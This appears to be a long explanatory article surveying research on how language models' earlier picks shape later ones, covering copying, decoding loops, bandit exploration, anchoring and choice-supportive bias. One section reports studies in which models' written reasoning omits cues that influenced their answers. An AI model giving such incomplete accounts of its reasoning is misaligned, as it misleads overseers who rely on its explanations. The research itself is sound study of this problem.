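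Models also differ in whether they copy a nearby answer or work out a rule. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying an example near the question gave one answer and applying the rule behind all the examples gave another. About a third of the models favored the copied answer. Most of the others favored the answer that followed the rule, and these models also tended to be more accurate. In *BiasICL* (2025), models diagnosed images of skin lesions and chest X-rays, and their rate of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt.

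### When the answer is always A

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in solved examples so that the correct answer was always A. They then tested whether models would favour A on a new question, and whether the models' written reasoning would mention the pattern. The setup resembles a run of twelve A's on changing menus, except that every A in the examples is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites this kind of test as evidence that a model's stated reasoning can leave out an influence on its answer.

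Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the test on later models, including DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's o4-mini and a Gemini model. Accuracy differed moderately depending on whether the correct answer came first. Models trained to reason were about as susceptible as the others, and both kinds rarely mentioned the pattern.

Some of that difference may come from position bias the models already had. In the same paper's experiments with images, models showed large accuracy gaps even without examples. Adding biased examples widened the gaps significantly only for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems.

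Yan and colleagues isolated the effect of the examples better by varying how many of them had the answer D. They reordered the options so that D was the correct answer in those examples. The table shows accuracy on MMLU questions after five examples.

| Examples with answer D | Correct answer is D | Correct answer is A, B or C |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| 75% | 66.9% | 62.3% |
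| 100% | 77.2% | 58.1% |

If each letter is correct equally often, overall accuracy falls only from 63.2% to 62.8%, so a tester who looked only at that figure would miss a large shift towards D.

Even an irrelevant phrase can make a choice more likely if it repeatedly appears with that choice. Yan and colleagues added a line such as "Looking forward to your choice." to every example whose answer was D, and to the test question. With two examples, accuracy on questions whose answer was D was 64.1% with the phrase and 60.0% without it. A stock phrase used by the narrator before every river turn in the forest story could have a similar effect.

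*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) set every example's answer to the same letter on MMLU's computer science questions. Accuracy changed considerably in smaller models and somewhat in larger ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's exam results showed that even ordinary examples can bias a large model.

A model that reasons in text may not mention that its earlier answers influenced it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested misleading cues other than repeated answers, such as a solved example with the wrong answer. When such an example changed the model's answer, a reasoning version of Gemini acknowledged the influence 49% of the time, while the best model without reasoning training did so 2% of the time. But when the researchers wrote an unusual answer into the assistant's earlier turn and asked the model to reconsider, the three reasoning models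 acknowledged its influence in 0–10% of the affected cases. If the model's reasoning in the forest story mentioned only the river's merits, that would be weak evidence that the eleven earlier A's had no effect.

### A worked example of feedback

The earlier calculation of a history effect started from three equally likely options. Suppose instead that the story offers two paths, and that the log-odds of A against B start at 0.4 (the numbers are again invented). Each earlier A adds 0.5 and each earlier B subtracts 0.5. After *a* picks of A and *b* picks of B,

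log-odds of A = 0.4 + 0.5(*a* − *b*).

To convert log-odds *x* into a probability, divide 1 by 1 + *e*^(−*x*). If the model keeps picking A, its probability rises as follows.

| Earlier A's | Log-odds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.95 |

The first pick can lead a run to settle on the option that was initially less likely. If the model happens to pick B on turn one, the log-odds of A over B fall to −0.1, so B becomes slightly more likely than A. With the feedback, twelve B's in a row happen in about one story in 16, compared with one in 57,000 without it.

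The formula puts no upper limit on the effect of earlier picks, but real effects level off. The next table therefore caps the total that earlier picks can add to the log-odds.

| Largest possible effect | Probability of A after five A's | Average further A's before a switch | Twelve A's from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1 in 470 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 1 in 21 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 6.7 | 1 in 10 |
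| No ceiling | 0.95 | no finite average | 1 in 4 |

With a ceiling, the chance of leaving A eventually stops shrinking, so every run ends. Without one, it shrinks so quickly that a story with five A's has an 87% chance of never leaving A. More generally, Chen and Wang proved that under plain sampling, a loop can last forever only if the chances of leaving it at each future repetition add up to a finite number.

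The decoder can make a run permanent even when there is a ceiling. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. Once A alone reaches the threshold, B can no longer be chosen. Without a ceiling, this happens after four A's in the example. With a ceiling of 1.5, A's probability never exceeds 0.87, so B stays available. But if the software first applies a temperature of 0.7, A's maximum probability rises to 0.94, which is enough to exclude B.

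Chen and Wang found this effect in real models. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the test, had no possible exit during their last ten repetitions. With plain sampling, every passage had a possible exit. Their models passed the threshold within a few repetitions, so most of the increase came early. A constant step of 0.5 is therefore a simplification. The repetitions were also exact, which probably allows a higher ceiling than a story whose menus change from turn to turn.

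### Why repetition can fail to change an answer

A ceiling also means that some preferences can persist however often the context repeats another option. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts containing a question, the same assertion of an answer repeated many times, and then a request for the answer. They proved that the model's next-token probabilities approach fixed values as the number of repetitions grows, and that these values need not favour the asserted answer.

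Attention computes a weighted average, so each new copy of an assertion changes the average less than the one before. Suppose the rest of the prompt has a total weight of 10 and each copy of the assertion has a weight of 1. The copies make up 9% of the average after one copy, 50% after ten, 91% after a hundred and 99% after a thousand. In a real model the weights also vary with distance, but Hu and colleagues showed that the averages still settle, layer by layer. Their proof assumes an unlimited context window and a common type of position encoding.

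Whether repeating an asserted answer makes the model switch to it depends on the limit of the log-odds of that answer against the model's original one as repetitions increase. If the limit is positive, enough repetition will make the model switch. If it's negative, further repetition eventually stops helping and the model stays with its original answer. Hu and colleagues observed both outcomes in six open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Some answers changed at once, some changed only after many repetitions, and some never changed.

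They also estimated the limit from the models' internal representations. On average, the sign of the estimate correctly indicated whether an answer would change in 80–86% of cases. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the estimate uses the model's internal state after the same 500 to 1,000 repetitions whose effect it predicts.

The theorem concerns exact copies of one assertion, so it doesn't directly cover a story in which each pick follows a new menu. If a similar ceiling applies there, it affects how to interpret an experiment with a forced history. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 1.5, if the log-odds of A started at −2, five forced A's would raise A's probability to 62% without the ceiling. With the ceiling, even a hundred would raise it only to 38%. The model would then pick B every time under greedy decoding, even though the history had raised A's probability from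 12% to 38%.

### When more copies make a word less likely

More repetition can also weaken an effect that it first strengthened. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability both immediately after the repeated block and at the end of a short new sentence that followed the block.

Immediately after the block, the noun's probability rose with each increase in the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 in the three models tested at that position. In the new sentence, its probability usually rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after thirty. Instruction tuning didn't remove the decline, which was larger in the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B than in the base model.

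Wang reports the decline in all 13 models tested, but measures it by comparing each word's highest probability with its probability after 30 copies, so the result can never be negative. The average curves are better evidence. They fell before the thirtieth copy in 12 of the 13 models, while the curve for SmolLM2-1.7B was still rising. The noun also remained far more likely than without repetition. In the four models Wang examined more closely, its average probability was 4–26% after 30 copies and below 0.1% with no repeated block.

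A menu choice falls somewhere between Wang's two tests. Narration and a new menu separate each pick from the previous one, as in the test with a new sentence, but the same "Choice:" comes before every pick, which favours copying. Twenty earlier A's may therefore not have a stronger effect than five.

### Loops that don't start with copying

A model can also begin to repeat itself before there is anything to copy. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences to Pythia models, a family of small research models, and let them continue under greedy decoding. The text fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then put two copies of each looping passage in a new prompt and let the model continue. The new prompt led to the same repeated text as the original sentence opening.

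After an ordinary opening, however, the model gave the looping passage a high probability from the start, while with the prompt made of copies, the probability began much lower and rose steeply over the first few repetitions. Different attention heads also contributed in the two cases. With the prompt made of copies, a few heads counteracted the repetition, and their effect grew with each cycle. After an ordinary opening, many heads each contributed a little to the loop, and none counteracted it significantly.

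Two heads in the main model supported repetition in both cases. After an ordinary opening, they became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the passage. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model first enters the loop for another reason, and the repeated text then triggers copying. In the forest story, a strong default might likewise produce the first few A's, and copying could then continue the run even if a new menu removed the original reason for choosing A.

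## How rewards turn an early pick into a fixed policy

If the traveller in the forest story sometimes finds food, the transcript shows how much food the chosen paths have provided, but not how much an untried path would provide. A model that keeps choosing the river because the traveller once found food there may never try the ridge, even if the ridge has more food.

Researchers study this problem with *bandit tasks*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A chooser picks repeatedly from several options, called arms, whose reward rates it doesn't know. It usually sees only the chosen arm's reward, so it has to balance *exploration*, trying arms to learn about them, against *exploitation*, picking the arm that looks best so far. When the chooser is a language model, the prompt contains the rules and a log of past choices and rewards. The chooser's *policy* is the rule it uses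 to turn that log into its next pick. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a method for making models explore more, treats the bandit task as a minimal test of any such method.

### Two planets with the same payoff

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a two-armed bandit. The prompt described a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y each round and tries to find as many gold coins as possible. It listed the result of every earlier visit, and the model replied with one letter. Each planet held gold on 25% of visits. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds at each of four decoder settings.

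The models almost always chose X first, as expected from label or position bias. At temperature 0, DeepSeek in 97% of its runs, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90% chose the same planet in at least 80 of the 100 trials. If each choice were a coin flip, about one run in a billion would be that lopsided.

That planet wasn't always X. At one of the settings with temperature 1, DeepSeek visited X on exactly 50% of trials on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.45. This is close to the maximum of 0.5, which would occur if half the runs always chose X and half always chose Y. People in an earlier experiment also averaged about an even split, but with a standard deviation of only 0.18. Coin flips would give 0.05 over 100 trials, so people weren't choosing purely at random, but most of them used both options regularly.

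At temperature 0, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of the visits where they found nothing, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. All three rarely or never switched after finding gold. A run contains about 75 empty visits, so 3% is roughly two switches per run.

This rigidity didn't reduce the models' rewards, because the planets were equally likely to yield gold. All three models found gold about 25 times per run, as any other pattern of visits would have done on average. Wang and colleagues criticise the models for exploring too little where information was most valuable. The criticism is fair in that the models had no advance information that the planets were equal, but the totals don't show any harm.

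In a second condition, planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. At temperature 0, the models chose X on 95–98% of trials, and their best totals came within about two rewards of the 75 that a perfect player would average. However, X was also the planet they tended to visit first. The default was never the worse option, so the experiment can't show how well the models would recover from a bad start.

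A few runs still seem to have settled on the wrong option, Y. DeepSeek almost never switched once a run was under way. It averaged 95%, and its runs varied about as much as they would if one in twenty had stayed on Y throughout. GPT-4.1 had a similar average, but its runs varied much less, which suggests that many of them chose Y occasionally.

### Why early luck lasts

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple learner, the one introduced earlier without its repetition term. Each planet has an estimated value Q, which starts at 0. After a visit, the learner updates the value of the planet it visited:

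Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is 1 if it found gold and 0 if it didn't. The learning rate α sets how far each result moves the estimate. The other planet's value stays the same. As before, the log-odds of choosing X over Y are β(Q_X − Q_Y), so a larger β makes the choice more deterministic. When the planets paid equally, the best fit had an average α between 0.09 and 0.22, which is slow learning, and a β just under 5.

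The next table shows how these two numbers can make the effect of early luck last. In each column, the learner finds gold on its first visit to X and nothing on later visits, and it has never visited Y. The values of α and β are illustrative.

| Results on X so far | Slow learner, α = 0.15, β = 5 | Slow learner, α = 0.15, β = 50 | Fast learner, α = 0.8, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
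| Gold, then two empty visits | 63% | 99.6% | 83% |
| Gold, then five empty visits | 58% | 97% | 50% |

The percentages are the chance of choosing X again. A slow learner keeps some of the credit from the first find for a long time, while a fast learner soon discounts that find. A high β makes the learner almost certain to choose the leading option, even when its lead is small.

In the extreme case, β is so high that the learner always picks the planet with the higher value and chooses at random when they tie. Once one planet yields gold, the learner visits only that planet. Empty visits bring its value closer to zero but never below it, while the other planet's value stays at exactly zero. This learner would switch 1.5 times per run on average, always before its first find, and would settle on each planet in half of its runs. DeepSeek behaved roughly like this, though only 62–67% of DeepSeek's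 and Gemini's runs stayed on a single planet for every trial after the opening phase.

The fitted learner is less rigid than the real models. Wang and colleagues capped β at 5, and nearly all the estimates hit that cap. Suppose X has reached its true value of 0.25 and Y is still at 0. With β at 5, the learner chooses X only 78% of the time, whereas the real models stayed after 91–97% of their empty visits. Staying 97% of the time would take a β of about 14. The fitted learner would also soon try Y, which would raise Y's value and remove most of the remaining preference for X.

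Wang and colleagues interpret the estimates at the limit as genuine determinism, but acknowledge that adding a term for plain repetition could show whether the formula was wrong instead. Without that term, the formula treats every repeated visit as an effect of rewards, even if the model was only copying its earlier answers.

Raising the temperature to 2 weakened the pattern but didn't remove it. Across runs, the standard deviation of the share of visits to X was still 0.36 for Gemini and 0.37 for DeepSeek, twice the human figure. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, so a 97% chance of staying at temperature 1 falls only to 85%, which is how often DeepSeek stayed after an empty visit at temperature 2.

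Gemini was an exception when X gave more reward. At temperature 2, it switched after half of its empty visits and a third of its successful ones, and its total fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid replies, but only about 2% of replies were invalid. A bigger cause is that the extra randomness made Gemini leave the better planet without helping it learn anything, so it chose that planet just 65% of the time.

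### Frequent buttons and rewarding buttons

An experimenter can separate copying from learning by making the most frequent option different from the one that has earned the highest rewards. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in a task with ten coloured buttons. They built forced histories by generating two to ten random presses and repeating the last one up to 100 times, then computed the model's probability for every button.

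They called a pick *greedy* if it had the best average reward of the buttons in the log, and *frequent* if it was the most common button but not the greedy one. So whenever a model made a frequent pick, it passed over a button with a higher average reward. The 2-billion-parameter model made frequent picks 96% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model 14%. This is the frequency bias mentioned earlier. As the repetitions increased, the small model became more certain and the large one less certain.

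The larger model had a different problem. It settled too early on the best of the few buttons it had tried, which Schmied and colleagues call *greediness*. When it played for itself and reasoned before each press, it tried an average of 6.5 of the ten buttons in 50 presses, while the 2B model tried four. Without reasoning, models of every size tried only about 2.5. Most of the exploration happened in the first ten presses.

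Both biases can produce a run of A's, but their effects differ after a bad result. If the river stops giving rewards, a greedy model will leave once the river's average reward falls below that of another path it has tried. A model with a strong frequency bias may stay, because each unrewarded visit adds another A for it to copy.

Giving the model the right method didn't prevent greedy choices. Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to follow *Upper Confidence Bound* (UCB), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average reward. The bonus is larger for options tried less often and infinite for untried ones. The model correctly worked out which button had the highest score 87% of the time. Even when its working was correct, it pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button the algorithm required only 21% of the time. In one reply, it gave the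 untried buttons infinite scores, then pressed green because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

The names of the options matter too. When the researchers replaced the colours with numbers, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the ten options instead of 65%. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) also found that the meaning of option names biases how models explore. In the forest story, a model might therefore try "Follow the river" more or less often than "Cut through the trees" before either path has given a reward.

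### Good options that a model never tries again

An early commitment is most harmful when the best option does badly in its first few tries and the model drops it. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* with five buttons, where the best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of the 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times and never returned to it. The researchers call this a *suffix failure*. More rounds don't help, because a model that never presses the button gets no evidence that it was wrong to drop it.

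The other runs mostly found the best button quickly and stayed with it. A tester who saw only one of these runs would conclude that GPT-4 had solved the task. More randomness in sampling again made little difference. In shorter runs, ten at each temperature, five at temperature 0 and four at temperature 1 never chose the best button in the second half.

One prompt did work. It hinted at the need to explore, gave the number of presses and average reward for each button instead of the raw log, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Only 3% of 40 runs then ended in a suffix failure, compared with 12% when the same prompt used the raw log. With some other prompts, GPT-4 gave a probability for each button, and the press was drawn from those probabilities. This prevented suffix failures, but the model kept pressing all five buttons about equally often and never concentrated on the best.

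Models have improved a lot since then, but they still explore poorly in at least some settings. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) had models choose which options to measure, with noisy results, before making a final pick. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.93 points through poor exploration and 0.16 through a poor final pick, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.70 and 0.38, respectively. Both ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so these figures may overstate the problem for models that reason at length.

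### How training changes exploration

Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller models with reinforcement learning, which strengthened the models' own reasoning when it led to high rewards. In logs with up to ten repetitions, the 2B model's share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. Most of those choices shifted to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far, whose share rose from 8% to 35%. With many repetitions, however, frequency bias remained high.

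The share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. It rose further, from about 50% to 70%, when training included a bonus for pressing an untried button. The most effective change was to make the model press every button once at the start. The 27B model then performed almost as well as UCB without any extra training, so it could already use the information well but had not been collecting enough of it.

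Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that training can also increase premature commitment. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on a five-armed bandit, with a prompt that summarised each arm's past results. The table compares versions of the 7B model with two standard algorithms over 64 runs of 300 rounds. "Greedy" always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Chooser | Best arm chosen | Greedy picks in first 50 rounds | Runs that never chose the best arm after round 150 |
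|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 49% | 0% |
| Trained on the task's rewards | 80% | 78% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 86% | 85% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 81% | 83% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 72% | 90% | 25% |

Training improved the model's average performance but introduced a failure it hadn't shown before. The counts are small (9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three), and UCB also failed in three runs. The evidence that the trained models differ from the untrained model is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ from UCB.

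The model trained to match UCB rewarded itself with a smaller exploration bonus than its teacher used. UCB's bonus for an option is

C × √(ln t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the chooser has picked that option, and C is a constant, here 0.5. For an option picked once, the bonus is 0.99 at round 50 and 1.19 at round 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. In its written reasoning, the trained model nearly always replaced ln t with ln(N + 1). Its bonus for the same option stays at 0.42 however long the option goes unused.

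Chen and colleagues suggest that imitation encouraged this shortcut. Late in a run, UCB has enough data to pick the greedy arm almost every time, so a model rewarded for matching UCB can always be greedy and miss only the small share of reward from the few rounds in which UCB explores.

The two sets of results are compatible because the models started with opposite problems. Training made Gemma 2 2B try more options when it had been trying too few, while Qwen 2.5 7B had spread its picks too widely and learned to concentrate them, though in a few runs it concentrated them on the wrong arm. Whether reinforcement learning lengthens a streak of identical choices therefore depends on the model's earlier behaviour and on what the training rewards.

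### When the model can see what the other option paid

Models can also be too quick to switch. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between A and B for 100 trials. After every choice, the models saw what both options had paid. On average across four tasks, they chose the option that had just paid more on 78–91% of trials, depending on the model and the format of the history, compared with 67% for people. Here too, changing the temperature had very little effect.

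On each trial of one task, either A gave 6 points or B gave 9, with equal probability, and the other option gave nothing, so B was better on average. When the history was presented as a chat, both models always picked whichever option had given points on the previous trial, so they chose B only about half the time. The models switched readily here, unlike in the rigid runs on the two planets, but they ignored the long-run averages just as much.

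The feedback may explain the difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model that stayed on X never saw gold on Y. In this one, the log showed a missed reward every time the other option paid more. But the experiments also used different models, payoffs and prompts, and neither tested the same model with both kinds of feedback.

The last result influenced people less directly. In a task where B usually gained 1 point but occasionally lost 10, people who had just chosen A switched to B more often after seeing B's rare loss (58%) than after seeing its usual gain (48%). Surprise seems to make people switch, even to the option that has just done badly. The models did not show this effect.

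### Repetition without reward in people and models

To separate habit from reward in people, Sugawara and Katahira (2021, *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*) ran a two-option bandit task online with 143 people in each of two feedback conditions. People at first appeared to learn more from good results than from bad ones, but that difference disappeared once the researchers added a term to their learning model for repeating recent choices regardless of the results. When they reanalysed two older datasets, the difference remained in only one. Hoxha and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine datasets that found both unequal learning and choice repetition in people.

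Sugawara and Katahira used simulations to show that a habit of repeating choices can easily be mistaken for biased updating, and vice versa. When they simulated learners who only repeated themselves and fitted a formula without a repetition term, the learners appeared to be biased towards good results. Learners with biased updating and no habit appeared to have a habit if the formula included only that term. A formula with both terms identified the correct process in each case.

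The fit in the two-planet experiment has the same weakness. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that a language model, like people, gives more weight to results that confirm its choices. That finding may have the weakness too. The two formulas the paper compared differ only in their learning rates, so a habit of repeating choices could account for part of the result.

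Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a task in which pressing a button earns nothing, so reward can't explain a repeated choice. Four buttons each light up red or green. One is red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the chooser has to identify the odd one after 2 to 15 presses. Repeating a button can still be sensible, since the best strategy is to keep testing the button that currently seems most likely to be the odd one. The researchers therefore blocked some buttons at random in each round to see what a chooser did when its preferred button was unavailable.

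They fitted a formula that included the evidence for each button, fixed preferences among the buttons, and an *inertia* term that raises the chance of repeating the last button press, whatever colour the button showed. Inertia was largest in several of the weakest models and tended to shrink when models reasoned at length. This term may miss part of the habit because it tracks only the last press. In Sugawara and Katahira's human data, a similar term removed only part of the false learning bias, and a term covering several past choices removed the rest.

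Even with extended reasoning, the models chose their presses less well than people did. Poor presses lowered the models' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for people. The models were better than people at drawing correct conclusions from the evidence they had collected. Errors at that step lowered their accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 5.8 for people.

A visible record of past choices doesn't always produce inertia, however. When Foster told six models to choose each of two actions with 50% probability and showed them their earlier choices without rewards, five switched on 80–99% of turns and the sixth, Nemotron, on 41%. Those models were told to mix their choices, whereas a model in a bandit task is told to maximize its total reward, which gives it a reason to stay with an option that has already been rewarded.

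People's habit of repeating a choice may also fade with time. *From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* found that people were more likely to repeat a choice when less time had passed since the last one. But a pause between requests doesn't change a language model's context, so an earlier answer of A has the same influence after a week as after a second.

### When the payoffs change

Choosing from habit is easiest to tell apart from choosing for reward when a good option turns bad. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and psychologists count the errors from following the old rule. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models outperformed people on some tests of learning from feedback. But on the card task, the models' errors from following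 the old rule outnumbered all their other errors.

Reasoning can help a model adjust when the evidence starts to favour a different option. Guiomar and colleagues examined one game in which the evidence favoured button C at first, then button A from around the eleventh press. With little reasoning, the internal activity of gpt-oss 20b, an open model from OpenAI, stayed close to its typical pattern for C until the end. With more reasoning, the activity shifted to the pattern for A by the fourteenth press.

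The effect of past use varies among newer models that carry out longer tasks. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changed which options were reliable partway through a task. One model, mimo, adapted worst when the new target was an option it had never used, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 tended to keep using options that were still reliable while adding others. So if the food by the river ran out, how soon a model tried the ridge might depend on the model and on whether it had been there before.

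## Anchoring on a first number, option or answer

An early pick can also influence later ones even when no reward follows it. Psychologists call a simple form of this *anchoring*, in which a first value, option or answer pulls a later judgement towards it. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) recounts the classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who first saw the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who first saw 10.

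The *anchor index*, which measures the size of the pull, is the difference between two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. For example, if the median estimates are 30 and 52 after anchors of 10 and 65, the index is 22/55, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score about 0.4 to 0.6.

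### Numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on two kinds of question. In 60 questions, the model first had to answer whether the true value was higher or lower than an anchor (such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway) and then give its own estimate. The other 40 questions came after an unrelated number. For example, a question about a pelican's weight followed a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114. The researchers generally sampled 100 answers per condition and counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was statistically significant and large. The table shows the share of anchored questions for five of the models.

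| Model | After a comparison with the anchor | After an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33% | 5% |

The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, but this is weak evidence that reasoning itself helps. They are separate models rather than the others with reasoning switched on, and they did only slightly better than GPT-4o on the comparison questions. The rates may also be too high, because an estimate that moved far enough counted as anchored even if it moved away from the anchor.

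Telling models to think carefully and cautiously did not help in Huang and colleagues' tests. The overall rate rose from 35% to 37% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 43% for Qwen2.5 7B. Making the model set out a standard for its answer before answering cut Llama's rate to 25% but left Qwen's at 41%. Other studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites one that found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, and another in which anchoring in stronger GPT models persisted despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

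Jhang's own experiment covers newer models. It used 50 factual questions, with a high anchor of 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor of the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang told the models that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator. On a logarithmic version of the anchor index, Qwen3 8B scored 0.946 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.039. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen3's estimates were typically about 2.15 times higher after the high anchor than after the low one, so it came close to repeating the anchor. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was about 3%.

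Anchors also had only a small effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol answered too many questions correctly in a preliminary check, so Jhang left its anchoring results out of the formal tests. A model that can already answer a question correctly is unlikely to move towards a random number, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would respond to a question it can't answer.

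A model's susceptibility to anchors seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models resisted anchors when confidently wrong but shifted toward them when unsure, even if right. Position bias is also strongest when the choice is close.

Comparison questions could also affect estimates by leading the model to stay consistent with its first answer. Once a model has answered "Higher" than 2,500, an estimate of 1,200 would contradict it. Huang and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B by restoring parts of its internal activity on ten anchored questions. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" in the question affected the estimate, mainly through the early layers, but the model's own first reply had hardly any effect. Ten questions and one small model are too few to settle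 the matter, but most of the effect there seems to have come from the number itself.

### The first options in a long list

With two or three options, the position a model favours varies with the model and the set of options. In long lists, models more consistently favour early options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models from four families lists of 5 to 160 numbered candidates, with only one correct candidate in each, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and ranking search results. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models' picks became more concentrated on early candidates.

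The models' choices were still concentrated among the early candidates when the researchers reversed the numbering. This suggests that position is the cause, rather than a label bias toward the low numbers that early candidates normally have. Attention doesn't offer a simple explanation. With 80 candidates, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini both picked mostly from the front of the list, although Llama spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi put more attention on the later candidates.

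Lin and colleagues then kept the wrong candidates fixed and inserted the correct one at different places. Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct candidate less often the later it appeared, and the effect grew with the length of the list. In a more detailed version with 80 candidates, they first recorded which candidate the model chose when all of them were wrong. The model kept choosing that wrong candidate more often when the correct one appeared later.

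The researchers call the model's favourite wrong answer an anchor and conclude that early preferences become hard to overturn, but the experiment does not establish this. The model answers only after reading the whole list, and the favourite need not be near the top. A late correct answer would lose just as often if the model gave each candidate less weight the later it came, without any early commitment. Moving the favourite while keeping the correct answer in place would help to separate the two explanations.

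Splitting the list of candidates into small groups, or combining the answers from several shuffled orders, raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 candidates. Step-by-step reasoning also improved accuracy but did little to reduce the preference for early candidates.

### The model's own first answer

A model's earlier answer can act as an anchor when the model is asked the same question again. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London tested this by asking Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asking for a final answer in a second prompt. The conversation either still contained the model's first answer or had "xx" in its place.

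The second prompt also included advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was replaced by "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answers freely. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations, at temperature 1.

Averaged over all the advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. The next table shows how often four models changed their answer after contrary advice.

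| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% |

Seeing the answer also raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in it by 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*.

Plain copying could produce the same pattern. To test for it, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched from the visible answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one. The researchers consider this strong evidence against copying. The result does show that Gemma's answer still depended on the question, but a tendency to copy that is too weak to matter on such an easy question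 could still decide the answer when two latitudes are hard to choose between.

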